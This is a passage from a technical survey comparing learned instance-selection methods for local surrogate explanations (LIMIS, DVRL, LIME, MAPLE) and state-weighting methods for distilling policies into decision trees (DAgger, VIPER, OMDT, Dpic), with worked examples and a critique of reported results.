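The original two-level objective contains weights and no draws, so it is the decision to sample that rules out backpropagation. With a linear surrogate, one can put the selector's weights directly into SILO's weighted least-squares formula, b = (XᵀWX)⁻¹XᵀWy. Its derivative with respect to one weight is

∂b/∂wᵢ = (XᵀWX)⁻¹ xᵢ (yᵢ − xᵢ·b).

The ridge penalty only adds a constant to the diagonal of the matrix. The last bracket is the surrogate's current error on example i, so each example shifts the coefficients to fit its output more closely, unless the surrogate already matches it.

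Suppose a surrogate with one feature is fitted to two examples, both at x = 1, with outputs 1 and 3 and weights of 0.5. The fit without a penalty is b = 2. Raising the second weight slightly raises b by about the same amount, and raising the first weight lowers it. If the black box's output at the probe point x = 1 is 1, the surrogate's prediction of 2 is too high, so backpropagation lowers the second weight and raises the first. Backpropagation can judge each example separately from one fit, while REINFORCE needs many draws to do so.

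*LIMIS* tests this approach under the name "straight-through estimator", which it describes as replacing the sampling with direct weighted optimisation. The term usually refers to a slightly different method, in which the program still draws zeros and ones but, during backpropagation, treats each draw as if it were equal to its probability. This lets the gradient pass through the draw, but the gradient is then wrong for the function that the program actually computed.

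Gumbel-softmax, another alternative, softens the draw. One can keep an example with the right probability by generating a random u between 0 and 1 and checking whether

z + log(u/(1 − u))

is positive, where z is the example's logit. Gumbel-softmax replaces this yes-or-no check with a smooth curve:

weight = 1/(1 + exp(−(z + log(u/(1 − u)))/τ)).

The temperature τ controls how sharp the curve is. The *LIMIS* experiments use τ = 0.5. At that temperature, with z = 0, u = 0.73 gives a weight of 0.88 and u = 0.52 gives 0.54. As τ approaches zero, the weights approach zeros and ones, and their derivatives become zero almost everywhere again. A higher τ gives smoother gradients, but they are gradients for fractional weights rather than for a real selection.

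In *LIMIS*, direct weighting and Gumbel-softmax both reached a solution faster than REINFORCE, but their coefficients were less accurate with 1,000 or more training examples. *LIMIS* attributes this to too little exploration. That is plausible for direct weighting, which involves no randomness, but less obvious for Gumbel-softmax, which also uses random weights during training.

The comparison covers only ridge surrogates. A decision tree chooses its splits by comparing separate options, so a small change in the weights usually doesn't change the splits, and a derivative can't show what a different split would achieve. REINFORCE avoids this problem because it needs only the fitted tree's error.

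### One set of weights for every query

*LIMIS* also compares its method with learning to reweight, which Mengye Ren and colleagues designed in 2018 for training on unreliable labels. Their method takes a trial training step, checks which examples in the batch would reduce the error on a small validation set, and weights the examples accordingly. It also uses gradients and avoids random draws. However, it learns the same weights for all query points, which *LIMIS* gives as the reason the method recovered the coefficients so poorly.

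DVRL has the same restriction, although it uses REINFORCE. Yoon, Arık and Pfister (2019), in *Data Valuation using Reinforcement Learning*, developed it to estimate how much each training example contributes to a model's performance. *OpenDataVal* (2023), a benchmark for methods of this kind, writes its objective for numerical predictions as

minimise over h: E[(Y − m_h(X))²],

where m_h is the model m that minimises E[h(X, Y)(Y − m(X))²]. The two levels are the same as in RL-LIM, but h receives only the example and its true label. There is no query point among its inputs, so each example gets a single value. There is also no black box to imitate, since m learns the task directly.

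In each round, DVRL scores a batch of 2,000 examples, draws a subset, and trains the model on it for 200 gradient steps. It then compares the validation loss with a baseline, the moving average of that loss over about the last 20 rounds, and updates h with REINFORCE. This baseline needs no extra model, unlike the one in RL-LIM, but it is the same for every validation example.

A single value per example works well if an example is equally good or bad for every purpose. When the researchers replaced 20% of the training labels with random ones, DVRL ranked the bad examples almost perfectly on several datasets. A few hundred clean validation examples were enough, and on the income data ten gave reasonable results. DVRL also helped when the training data came from a different source than the data the model was used on. A spam filter trained on emails classified 68.4% of text messages correctly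 with equal weights and 90.3% with DVRL.

This design is unsuitable in principle for local surrogates. In Syn1, an example with a negative X₁₀ is useful at half of all query points and harmful at the other half. A single set of weights produces a single linear formula, so the best possible result is the global fit. RL-LIM can avoid this limit because its selector also receives the query point.

### Later selectors

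Some later methods applied DVRL's single value per example to other kinds of data. *Data Valuation for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) selects recorded steps for training a policy without new trial and error. Its selector scores each step from the recorded state, action, next state and reward. Its training signal compares the recorded steps with steps from the setting where the policy will be used. It also uses the probabilities directly in place of DVRL's zeros and ones. Training data for recommendation systems often pairs an item a user liked with one the user did not. *Beyond Models! Explainable Data Valuation and Metric Adaption for Recommendation* (2025) describes TIL, which learns the value of both items jointly and also solves a two-level problem.

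Other recent work does choose examples separately for each query, but to show to a person, not to train a surrogate. *Compact Example-Based Explanations for Language Models* (2026) explains a language model's output by selecting 1, 5, 10 or 25 training examples, starting from estimates of how much each one influenced that output. A simple version takes the examples with the highest estimated influence, and the paper proposes a score for judging whether a selection is relevant.

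*Feature Importance via Sets of Locally Performant Linear Models* (Tohidian, Hill and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the problem that RL-LIM addresses. Its method searches for a neighbourhood around the query point in which the model or the data behaves consistently. It then estimates each feature's importance from all the models that perform nearly as well as the best one there, instead of relying on a single fit. RL-LIM's reward scores one formula at one point, so it does not protect against reliance on a single fit.

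## How much did learned selection gain, and at what cost?

Yoon and colleagues compared LIMIS with LIME, SILO and MAPLE on artificial functions with known coefficients and on five real datasets. LIMIS did better in nearly every comparison, by a large margin on the artificial functions and some regression problems, but by a very small one on classification.

### Recovering known coefficients

The first three artificial functions are Syn1 and two variants of it, which differ only in the condition for using X₁ + 2X₂ instead of X₃ + 2X₄:

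- X₁₀ < 0 in Syn1,
- X₁₀ + exp(X₁₁) < 1 in Syn2,
- X₁₀ + X₁₁³ < 0 in Syn3.

Each function acted as its own black box, with ridge regressions as surrogates. *LIMIS* gives results that average as follows over the three functions:

| Method | AWD, 1,000 examples | AWD, 2,000 examples | AUC | Training time, 2,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIMIS | 0.398 | 0.294 | 0.72 | 92 min |
| MAPLE | 0.622 | 0.589 | 0.60 | 104 min |
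| SILO | 0.698 | 0.656 | – | 44 min |
| LIME | 1.637 | 1.563 | 0.52 | 21 min |

AWD is the distance between the surrogate's weights and the true ones. AUC is the chance that a random example from the correct side of the boundary gets a higher weight than a random one from the wrong side. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

With 2,000 examples, LIMIS had half MAPLE's error. Its AWD was lowest on Syn1, at 0.156, compared with 0.333 on Syn2 and 0.392 on Syn3, where the boundary is curved. By the 3.16p rule, putting 5%, 11% and 12% of the weight on the wrong side, respectively, would be enough to cause these errors.

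LIME's AWD of 1.563 is about what a single linear formula for the whole space would score (1.58 on Syn1 and Syn3, and slightly less on Syn2). The figure conflicts with a caption in the same paper, which gives LIME's AWD as above 1.6 at every distance from the boundary on all three functions. The comparison may also be unfair to LIME. With the software's default bins, its coefficients are not slopes, so they would differ from the true weights even with perfectly chosen examples.

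On Syn1, LIMIS had an AUC of 0.78, so a wrong-side example outranked a correct-side one in about 22% of pairs. That looks low for a method with such accurate coefficients, but AUC also falls when a selector leaves out good examples, which does little harm when the labels are exact. For example, a selector that gave high weights to 57% of the correct-side examples and ranked all other examples, wrong-side ones included, randomly near zero would have an AUC of 0.78, even though almost none of its weight would be on the wrong side.

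The selector also tended to give higher weights to examples near the query point, although its objective doesn't include distance. *LIMIS* concludes that the selector had learned a meaningful distance measure. But in these functions, nearby examples are more likely to be on the same side of the boundary, so a selector whose weights depended only on which side an example was on would show some of the same pattern.

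A fourth function, Syn4, has no boundary:

Y = sin(X₁) + 2cos(X₂) − 0.5X₃² − exp(−X₄),

with eleven features spread evenly between −1 and 1. The true weights are the slopes at the query point. LIMIS had an AWD of 0.251, MAPLE 0.325, SILO 0.341 and LIME 0.555. The lead over MAPLE shrank from 50% to 23%, and LIME did far better than one global linear formula, which would typically be off by about 1.4. Its distance rule works better here because the slopes change gradually, so nearby examples really are more relevant.

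### How much did REINFORCE add?

*LIMIS* compares its training algorithm, REINFORCE, with three alternatives that use gradients directly. These are the average AWDs on Syn1 to Syn3:

| Training method | 500 examples | 1,000 examples | 2,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE (LIMIS) | 0.597 | 0.398 | 0.294 |
| Gumbel-softmax | 0.505 | 0.421 | 0.319 |
| Straight-through estimator | 0.507 | 0.416 | 0.321 |
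| Learning to reweight | 0.676 | 0.654 | 0.744 |

With 500 examples, REINFORCE had an error 18% higher than Gumbel-softmax. With 1,000 it beat the best alternative by 4.2%, and with 2,000 by 8.0%. The paper's text gives the last figure as 6.4%, which doesn't match its table. At 1,000 examples, however, both Gumbel-softmax and the straight-through estimator were more accurate than REINFORCE on Syn3.

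REINFORCE also took 26% to 30% longer to train. With 2,000 examples, switching from MAPLE to Gumbel-softmax reduced the AWD by 0.270, and switching from there to REINFORCE reduced it by another 0.025. Most of the gain over MAPLE therefore comes from learning the weights to improve the surrogate, which Gumbel-softmax and the straight-through estimator also do.

The results for learning to reweight are harder to explain. *LIMIS* attributes the method's poor AWD to overfitting the fidelity score and to using the same weights for every query point. But a single set of weights can't achieve a lower AWD on Syn1 than the global fit's 1.58, and *LIMIS* reports 0.753 for the method. The weights must therefore have varied between query points, perhaps because the researchers reran the method for each one. That would be consistent with overfitting the fidelity score, because many different formulas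 can match the black box's output at a single point.

### Fidelity on real data

The real datasets range from about 40,000 to 600,000 rows:

- Blog, Facebook and News are regression problems about the popularity of online posts and articles.
- Adult is the income data.
- Weather is about predicting whether it will rain the next day.

The black boxes were XGBoost, LightGBM (which, like XGBoost, adds up many trees), a random forest and a neural network. The surrogates were ridge formulas and depth-3 trees. There were 40 comparisons in total, each averaged over ten runs.

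LIMIS had the highest NSE in 37 of them. Its median lead over the best rival was only 0.016, but in five cases the lead was more than 0.15. All five used ridge surrogates on regression data. The table shows a range of cases, including the three that LIMIS lost:

| Dataset and black box | Surrogate | NSE of LIMIS | NSE of best rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook, random forest | ridge | 0.436 | 0.180 (LIME) |
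| Blog, neural network | ridge | 0.718 | 0.562 (MAPLE) |
| Blog, XGBoost | ridge | 0.868 | 0.825 (MAPLE) |
| Adult, XGBoost | tree | 0.989 | 0.987 (SILO) |
| Adult, neural network | tree | 0.945 | 0.947 (SILO) |
| Weather, XGBoost | ridge | 0.988 | 0.990 (MAPLE) |
| Weather, neural network | ridge | 0.976 | 0.980 (SILO) |

Differences of 0.002 are too small to interpret, because the tables don't show how much the scores varied between runs. For Blog with XGBoost, *LIMIS* gives 0.8679 as the NSE in one table and as the LMAE in another. The two measures have different units, so the match is probably a copying error. The same LMAE appears in two further tables, so the NSE may be the wrong one.

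In 2019, Yoon and colleagues measured fidelity in logits, which spread confident predictions far apart. This undermines their suggestion that classification gives higher scores because most predicted probabilities are close to 0 or 1 and therefore easy to copy.

On the Facebook data, the type of surrogate mattered more than the choice of examples. When LIMIS imitated LightGBM, its NSE was 0.427 with ridge formulas and 0.919 with depth-3 trees. MAPLE with trees scored 0.858, twice as high as LIMIS with ridge. Trees had no such advantage on the News data, where switching LIMIS from ridge to trees lowered its NSE for LightGBM from 0.594 to 0.410.

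The test also suits LIMIS in two ways. NSE measures the match at the query point, which is close to what the selector learns to optimise, and the researchers tuned LIMIS to maximise fidelity on validation data. For the rivals, *LIMIS* lists only the public software used. MAPLE and SILO were often within 0.02 of LIMIS, so modest tuning of these two might have changed some rankings.

### Accuracy against the true outcomes

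*LIMIS* also compares the surrogates' predictions with the real outcomes. In the main results (ridge for regression and trees for classification), LIMIS was more accurate than its teacher in 8 of 20 cases. The largest gap was on the News data with a random forest as the teacher. The ridge surrogates had a mean absolute error of 2,396, which was 29% less than the forest's, and an NSE of 0.652.

The choice of error measure may explain some of this improvement. The average News target is about 3,395 but the median is 1,400, because a few articles are far more popular than the rest. Training on squared error pulls a model's predictions toward the average, whereas predictions near the median give a lower mean absolute error. A surrogate could therefore score better just by predicting lower numbers, without capturing any more information about the articles.

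Local surrogates can also do worse than one simple model for the whole dataset. On the Facebook dataset with LightGBM, LIMIS had an error of 24.84, while a global ridge regression trained on the true outcomes had 24.64. The other local methods had errors of 38 to 42, and LightGBM itself had 20.22. When depth-3 trees imitated a random forest on the same dataset, LIMIS had an error of 22.44 and one global tree had 22.28.

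The Facebook errors are also strangely large. The target is a number of comments, which can't be negative and averages 7.2 in the dataset, so always predicting zero would give an error of 7.2. The four black boxes had errors of 18 to 30. The test posts probably attracted far more comments than the average post in the dataset. If so, the Facebook results show how the methods handle a shift in the data, and may not be typical of their performance.

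On the Blog data, the global ridge regression is a weak baseline. Its error was 8.42, while always predicting zero would give about 6.6 if the test posts are typical. LIMIS beat both, with errors of 4.97 to 5.29. LIME was worse than both, with errors of 9.4 to 19.2.

### Error near the query point

*LIMIS* also reports neighbourhood LMAE, the average error after adding a little noise to the input. With XGBoost and ridge surrogates, the noise raised LIMIS's error by 2.5% on Blog, 2.2% on Facebook, 1.4% on News, 0.4% on Adult and 7.7% on Weather. LIMIS still had the lowest neighbourhood error on all five datasets.

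*LIMIS* treats a small increase in error after noise is added as evidence that its explanations hold around the query point. The increase is a poor measure of this, because a surrogate can be equally wrong with and without the noise. On Facebook with XGBoost, LIME had the smallest increase, 0.8%, although its error was five times that of LIMIS. The neighbourhood error is more useful, but *LIMIS* doesn't report a constant surrogate's score on the same noisy inputs for comparison.

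One of these results, the LIMIS error for Facebook with LightGBM, is probably wrong. The neighbourhood table gives 8.217 at the query points and 8.250 around them. A table covering all four black boxes gives 21.29 at the query points, and has 8.217 in the next column, under the neural network. The two tables agree on LIME, SILO and MAPLE, so someone probably copied the 8.217 for LIMIS from the neural network column by mistake.

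Alternatively, the larger table may have the two LIMIS figures swapped. LIMIS's error on the neural network would then be 21.29, nearly twice SILO's 11.52, which is possible but unlikely given LIMIS's much better NSE there. If 21.29 is correct for LightGBM, LIMIS still beat SILO's 30.07, but by 29% instead of 73%. The 8.250 figure is also doubtful, because an error measured around the query points is unlikely to be less than half the error at them.

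The text adds to the confusion by reporting neighbourhood errors of 25.56 for LIMIS, 42.21 for MAPLE and 39.51 for LIME in this case. All three are slightly above the methods' errors against the true outcomes, so these figures probably measure accuracy, not fidelity.

### Running time

LIMIS needs a long training run before it can explain anything. These are the times on one NVIDIA V100 graphics processor, without the time to train the black box:

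| Dataset | Rows | Training | One explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 48,842 | 21 min | 0.8 s |
| News | 39,644 | 49 min | 1.1 s |
| Blog | 60,021 | 56 min | 1.7 s |
| Weather | 112,925 | 1 h 17 min | 0.7 s |
| Facebook | 603,713 | 3 h 27 min | 1.2 s |

Most of the computation in training goes into fitting surrogates over many rounds. Fitting one ridge regression with d features to N examples takes time proportional to d²N. On the Adult, Weather and Blog datasets, the selector often converged after about 1,000 rounds.

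LIME needs no training but took about 30 seconds per explanation on Facebook, because it has to run the black box on many invented inputs. At those speeds, LIMIS would make up for its training time after about 430 explanations. That number depends heavily on how fast the black box is. If LIME took three seconds, about what Ribeiro and colleagues needed for a random forest, LIMIS would need about 6,900 explanations. LIME is therefore much faster overall for explaining one rejected loan application, but a bank that must explain every decision would quickly make up for the time spent training LIMIS.

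The selector learns from the outputs of one black box, so a bank that retrains its model would probably have to retrain the selector too. The bank must also keep the training examples and their recorded outputs available for each new fit.

### Did LIMIS use only a few examples?

*LIMIS* describes its method as selecting a small number of valuable examples, although each final surrogate is a weighted fit to all the training examples. The table shows how much the error rose when the researchers drew a random subset for the final fit instead, using XGBoost and ridge surrogates:

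| Dataset | LMAE, all examples weighted | LMAE, random subset | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blog | 0.868 | 0.882 | 1.6% |
| Facebook | 6.394 | 6.671 | 4.3% |
| News | 436.9 | 455.2 | 4.2% |
| Adult | 0.1397 | 0.1465 | 4.9% |
| Weather | 0.1129 | 0.1157 | 2.5% |

Such small increases might mean that the low-weight examples contribute little, which would support the claim that a few examples are enough. They might also mean that the random subsets were large. The expected size of a subset is the sum of the weights, so an average weight of 1% would select about 6,000 examples from the Facebook dataset. A surrogate fitted to that many examples would usually resemble the weighted fit to the whole dataset.

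The λ experiment on the artificial functions doesn't settle this either, because its average weights come from those functions and not from real data. A more direct test would keep only the 20, 100 or 1,000 examples with the highest weights, refit the surrogate and compare the errors. Without such a test, the results support the weaker claim that unequal weights suited to each query point improve the fit, but they do not establish that a real surrogate needs only a handful of examples.

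### Independent evidence

No one appears to have published an independent replication of these results or a later benchmark that includes LIMIS, although the code for the 2019 version is public. *BayLIME* (2020) mentions RL-LIM among related methods but doesn't test it. RL-LIM chooses among real training examples, but *BayLIME* describes it as choosing among LIME-style altered inputs.

*Probabilistic Linear Explanations* (Koriche, Lagniez and Tran, 2026) compared LIME and MAPLE with two new methods that force each formula to match the black box exactly at the query point and to use at most k features. MAPLE consistently used too many features, and LIME systematically missed the black box's prediction at the query point. LIME's misses are consistent with its low NSE in *LIMIS*. LIMIS does not force an exact match either, so it could also miss, but nobody has run it on this benchmark.

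A comparison with *BELLA* (Radulovic, Bifet and Suchanek, 2023) would be especially useful, because BELLA also adapts its examples to the surrogate but has no selector to train. It sorts the examples by distance from the query point and fits a linear formula to the nearest ones, trying every neighbourhood size from twice the number of features up to the full dataset. It keeps the size with the best fit after subtracting a margin of error, which favours larger neighbourhoods. BELLA also reports how many other examples the formula covers (476 in one case), which LIMIS does not.

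Radulovic and colleagues compared BELLA with LIME, SHAP (which computes Shapley values) and MAPLE, but not with LIMIS. If BELLA came close to LIMIS on real data, most of LIMIS's gain would come from adjusting the neighbourhood's size, and its neural network would add little. BELLA would probably do badly on Syn1, because its distance measure treats X₁₀ like the ten other features there.

All the LIMIS experiments used tabular data. Yoon and colleagues wrote in 2019 that extending the method to other kinds of data would be straightforward, but they didn't try it on images or text. A weight for a single pixel would mean little to a reader, so a surrogate for images would first need more readable features.

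They also did not test whether these explanations help people understand a black box better. *LIMIS* leaves studies with human subjects to future work and offers examples instead. Its surrogates for XGBoost gave humidity and wind gust speed more weight on days with heavy rain than on days with light rain, which sounds plausible but can't be checked against known weights. In its demonstration with ten people from the income data, one person with a capital gain of 15,000 and a high predicted income is told to increase the gain to 10,000. This is presumably a misprint, which a study with real users might have caught.

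## Which states should a policy's surrogate be trained on?

A surrogate that drives a vehicle can reach parts of the road where the teacher never drove. It has no training examples there, so one mistake makes another more likely. Its training states therefore have to cover the places where the surrogate will go as well as those where the teacher goes.

### How one mistake leads to others

The simplest method, behaviour cloning, records the teacher's states and actions and fits the surrogate to them. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) considers a surrogate that disagrees with its teacher in a fraction ε of the states the teacher visits. In an episode of T steps, this surrogate can make as many as T²ε mistakes, which is T times the εT that its error rate on the teacher's states would suggest.

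At each step the surrogate has a chance of about ε of leaving the teacher's path. In the worst case it never returns and gets all the remaining steps wrong, up to T of them. Since it has T chances to leave, the expected number of wrong steps is at most T × ε × T. Doubling the length of a drive therefore quadruples the worst-case number of wrong steps.

Ross and his co-authors cite an example in which a model predicts each item of a sequence from the previous one. The model learns from correct previous items, but in use it has to rely on its own last prediction. The expected number of mistakes is

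T/2 − (1 − (1 − 2ε)^(T+1))/(4ε) + 1/2.

For ε = 0.01, this gives 0.5 mistakes in 10 steps, 1.9 in 20 steps and 29 in 100 steps. If mistakes didn't spread, there would be 0.1, 0.2 and 1.

Recording more of the teacher's episodes may not help. Ross and colleagues trained a student on a human player's driving in the racing game Super Tux Kart, on a track that floats in space. The student was a linear formula that computed the steering from the colours in a 25 × 19 image. Extra laps of training data did not reduce the student's falls, because the laps were all very similar and didn't show how to recover from a mistake.

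### Asking the teacher about the surrogate's own states

DAgger, short for dataset aggregation, is their solution. It works in rounds:

1. Fit a first surrogate to the teacher's episodes.
2. Let the surrogate act, and record the states it reaches.
3. Ask the teacher what it would do in each of those states, and add the answers to all the earlier examples.
4. Fit a new surrogate to the whole collection, and return to step 2.

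At the end, one keeps the surrogate that did best in validation. Step 3 is tedious for a human teacher but easy for a neural network, which can answer in any state.

After 15 rounds of one lap each, DAgger had produced a kart controller that never fell off the track. The controller was still a linear formula fitted by ridge regression, so the improvement came from the choice of states, not from extra capacity.

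Early surrogates can also fill the collection with useless states. In Super Mario Bros., some got stuck against an obstacle and recorded the same situation over and over. Letting the teacher take some actions in early rounds raised the average distance per stage slightly, from 2,980 to 3,030, out of about 4,200 to 4,300 for a full stage.

DAgger's guarantee limits the extra cost to about uTε, where ε is now the error on states that the surrogates reach. The factor u is the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the teacher takes over afterwards. If the teacher can recover within a few steps, u is a small constant and the bound grows only linearly with T. But if one wrong action can forfeit the rest of the episode, u can be as large as T, and the bound is no better than T²ε.

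The benefit also depends on how strongly actions affect later inputs. The same researchers used DAgger to read handwritten words, where the previous letter was the only part of the input that came from the model's own predictions. Accuracy rose from 83.6% to 85.5%. *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (2025) reports that behaviour cloning was inefficient compared with DAgger in tests with about 40,000 distilled policies, although the students almost always matched their teachers on simple control tasks.

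In a very small environment, one can avoid the problem by querying the teacher on every state. Garrido-Merchán did this for the key-and-door game and weighted each state by how often the teacher visits it.

### VIPER: weighting states by the cost of a mistake

DAgger chooses where to collect examples but weights them all equally. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) adds a weight for each state and calls the resulting algorithm VIPER. VIPER needs the teacher's action values Q(s,a) as well as its chosen actions, and a plain black box provides only the actions.

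Each round begins as in DAgger. The latest tree plays several episodes (in the first round, the teacher plays them), and the teacher's action in each state goes into the collection. VIPER then gives every state in the collection the weight

w(s) = V(s) − min_a Q(s,a),

which is the expected reward lost by taking the worst possible action once and then following the teacher. It draws a new training set from the collection, with probabilities proportional to these weights, and fits a tree to it. The fitting algorithm is CART, which builds a tree by repeatedly choosing the split that best separates the labels. CART needs no modification, because costly states simply appear more often in its training set. After the last round, VIPER returns the tree that did best in validation.

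Suppose a vehicle can steer left, straight or right. On an open road, all three actions are worth nearly the same, whereas just before a left-hand bend, any action except "left" causes a crash that ends the episode:

| State | Q(left) | Q(straight) | Q(right) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open road | 99.8 | 100 | 99.5 | 0.5 |
| Before the bend | 80 | 0 | 0 | 80 |

Suppose the collection has 990 open-road states and 10 bend states. The bend states are 1% of the collection, but their total weight is 800, compared with 495 for the open-road states, so they make up about 62% of the resampled training set.

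Suppose the tree has room for only one more split. One candidate would correct its action in 50 open-road states, and the other in all 10 bend states. Training the tree to minimise the number of mistakes would favour the first, which raises action agreement by five percentage points instead of one. VIPER's weights favour the second, which prevents a loss of 10 × 80 = 800 units of reward over these states, while the first prevents a loss of at most 50 × 0.5 = 25.

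The weighting makes the fit depend on fewer examples. The collection contains 1,000 states, but its effective sample size is only about 26 by the formula given earlier. The tree could therefore fit accidental features of the ten bend states, and the remedy is to collect more bend states in later rounds.

Some teachers choose actions by probability and have no Q-values. For these, Bastani and colleagues use the logarithm of each action's probability in place of its Q-value, so the weight is the logarithm of the ratio between the highest and lowest probabilities. The weight is about 4.6 for a teacher that gives its three actions probabilities of 98%, 1% and 1%, and 0.29 for one that gives them 40%, 30% and 30%. It measures how strongly the teacher favors one action, which is not always how much reward depends on the choice.

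*Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses a different weight, the average Q-value minus the lowest. This weight would be about 27 before the bend. If "straight" were also safe there and worth 80, the weight would rise to 53, even though a random mistake would be less likely to cause a crash. VIPER's weight would be 80 in both cases.

### What the error bound covers

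Bastani and colleagues prove that the surrogate earns at most about Tε less reward than the policy, plus a smaller term. Here ε is the average of the surrogate's mistakes, each multiplied by the weight of its state. DAgger's bound instead multiplies every mistake by u, the most reward that any single mistake could lose.

In the vehicle example, u is 80. If a surrogate errs in 50 of 1,000 states, all on the open road, DAgger's bound allows a loss of 0.05 × 80 = 4 per step, while the weighted bound allows 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.025. The weighted bound grows in proportion to T as long as the surrogate is accurate in critical states, but DAgger's bound can grow with T² no matter how accurate the surrogate is in those states.

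They also constructed a case in which choosing the surrogate with fewer mistakes gives the worse policy. An agent starts in the middle of a corridor. For one choice of constants, the reward is 30 for taking a side door near the left end and 29.5 for reaching the right end. The teacher walks left and takes the side door. A surrogate that always walks left disagrees with the teacher only at the door, but it walks past and earns nothing. A surrogate that always walks right disagrees with the teacher in almost every state but earns 29.5.

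The proof does not cover VIPER's trees because it requires a convex loss, meaning roughly that the error has no false minimum where training could get stuck. The bound also depends on ε, the smallest weighted error the surrogate's model class can achieve. If a depth-3 tree can't match the teacher's actions in the critical states, ε stays large and the bound guarantees little.

### Results from 2018

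VIPER's trees matched their teachers' rewards on three simple tasks and came close on a harder one, half-cheetah, in which a simulated two-legged body has to run:

| Task | Nodes in tree | Tree's reward | Teacher's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole (balance a pole on a cart) | 3 | 200 | 200 |
| Toy Pong | 31 | 250 | 250 |
| Atari Pong | 769 | 21 | 21 |
| Half-cheetah | 9,757 | 4,014 | 4,189 |

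On Atari Pong, the teacher saw the screen, but the tree received seven numbers extracted from it, including the ball's position and velocity.

To measure the effect of the weights, the researchers compared VIPER with DAgger on Atari Pong. To reach a perfect score of 21, DAgger needed a decision tree with 7,967 nodes, while VIPER needed one with 769. For a score of 20, DAgger needed 3,459 nodes and VIPER needed 127. Both methods collect states in the same way, so this is good evidence that the weights help, although it comes from only one game.

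In a later experiment on Pong, Li, Yu and colleagues (2021, *Neural-to-Tree Policy Distillation with Policy Improvement Criterion*) kept VIPER's weights but used only states from the teacher's episodes, with a tree-size limit of 80. The trees copied the teacher about as faithfully as before but scored −7.6 instead of 21, so the weights alone were not enough.

Bastani and his co-authors wanted small trees mainly so that a computer could prove things about them. In toy Pong, a wall replaces the opponent and the player must never miss the ball. The 31-node tree got the highest possible score, yet the verification program found a starting position near the edge of the screen from which the paddle might oscillate and miss. Either adding one rule at the top of the tree or making the paddle slightly longer fixed this, and the program then proved in under five seconds that the tree never loses from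 any of the starting states considered.

For cart-pole, the researchers used a linear approximation of the physics to prove that the tree keeps the pole up for the first ten steps. The tree and its neural teacher both had perfect scores, but neither was stable, which would require the system to settle at its goal. The researchers then distilled a classical controller into a tree with three nodes and a linear formula in each leaf, and verified that this tree was stable near the upright position.

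They also measured how far one can change a Pong state before the chosen action changes. The measurement took under 2.9 seconds per state for the tree. For a neural network, a specialised tool took between 12 and 649 seconds on four states and had not finished the fifth after an hour.

A tree that a computer can check may still be too large for a person to read. The perfect Pong tree has 385 leaves, and the half-cheetah tree has nearly 4,900. *Principal Prototype Analysis on Manifold for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) criticises VIPER as limited to settings with few input features and poorly suited to continuous control. VIPER can handle continuous control, as it did for half-cheetah, but the resulting tree is hard to read.

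### When the tree is too small to follow its teacher

Vos and Verwer (2023), in *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes*, tested how good VIPER's trees are for their size. Their method, OMDT, expresses the environment and the rules for a valid tree as one large optimisation problem. A standard solver then searches for the tree of a given depth with the highest return, without imitating a teacher.

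They compared depth-3 trees on 13 small environments and gave VIPER a perfect teacher. With up to two hours per run, OMDT had the higher return on eight environments, tied on three and lost on two. These are some of the results, on a scale where 0 is a random policy and 1 is the best policy of any size:

| Environment | VIPER | OMDT |
|---|---|---|
| Blackjack | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Frozen lake, 4 × 4 | 0.67 | 0.96 |
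| Frozen lake, 12 × 12 | 0.19 | 0.68 |
| XOR | 0.34 | 1.00 |
| Tic-tac-toe | 0.80 | 0.43 |

In frozen lake, an agent must cross slippery ice without falling into holes. On the 12 × 12 grid, the teacher often goes through the right-hand side. VIPER's tree used some of its eight leaves to copy the teacher there, although the tree never reached that area. It had too few remaining leaves to avoid the holes on the left, where it went.

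DAgger's guarantee assumes that some surrogate in the class can imitate the teacher well. A depth-3 tree often can't, so the teacher's route may be a poor choice for it. VIPER's weights don't account for this, because Q(s,a) is the value of an action if the teacher makes every later decision. A route across narrow ice can have a high Q-value and still be a bad choice for a tree that will make a mistake two steps later.

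The XOR result has a different cause. The correct action in that environment depends on two features together. CART chooses one split at a time and can miss such a pair no matter which states it is trained on, just as a random forest can miss X₁₀ in Syn1.

OMDT needs a complete description of the environment, while VIPER only needs a simulator. OMDT's solver proved that its tree was the best possible in only seven of the 13 environments. On tic-tac-toe, which has 2,424 states, it failed to match VIPER within two hours. OMDT's trees are not fitted to a black box, so they can replace a policy but not explain it.

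### Counting the cost of each action

VIPER's weight for a state depends on the worst action, even if the tree would choose a much better one. If three actions are worth 100, 99 and 0, the state has a weight of 100, and VIPER treats the second and third actions as equally wrong. Li and colleagues' method, Dpic, instead penalizes the tree by 1 for the second action and 100 for the third. It chooses splits to reduce the sum of these penalties, V(s) − Q(s, tree's action), over the training states.

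Dpic collects all its states from the teacher's episodes. States that only a surrogate reaches can change the structure of the tree, which Li and colleagues consider a distortion if the tree is meant to show how the teacher behaves. On Pong, Dpic's trees scored about as well as VIPER's trees of the same maximum size and visited states closer to the teacher's, with a measured distance of 0.087 compared with 0.345 for VIPER. Teacher-only states can therefore work if the method takes the consequences of each action into account.

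The basic version performs badly when the tree is very small. With three nodes on cart-pole, it scored 17.8, compared with 175.7 for behaviour cloning. Li and colleagues explain that a small tree behaves differently from its teacher and so reaches states for which no costs were collected. They added a penalty for every disagreement with the teacher, which raised the score to 175.7. With 31 nodes, the basic version scored 199.2 out of 200.

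Across three control tasks and six tree sizes, some version of Dpic had the highest return in 15 of 18 cases. This overstates Dpic's advantage because the comparison included four versions of it and only three rival methods, and the researchers chose the penalty's strength based on the resulting return. In a driving simulator, the penalised version of Dpic averaged 16.0, compared with 15.6 for VIPER without new states and 16.6 for the teacher. These differences are small relative to the standard deviations, which were between 6 and 8.

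### Several agents

Critical states are harder to identify in a team of agents, because one agent's mistake may matter only if the others act correctly. For example, suppose two defenders have to cover two targets. If one goes to the wrong target, the other cannot save the round, so an example of good play from that state is of little use.

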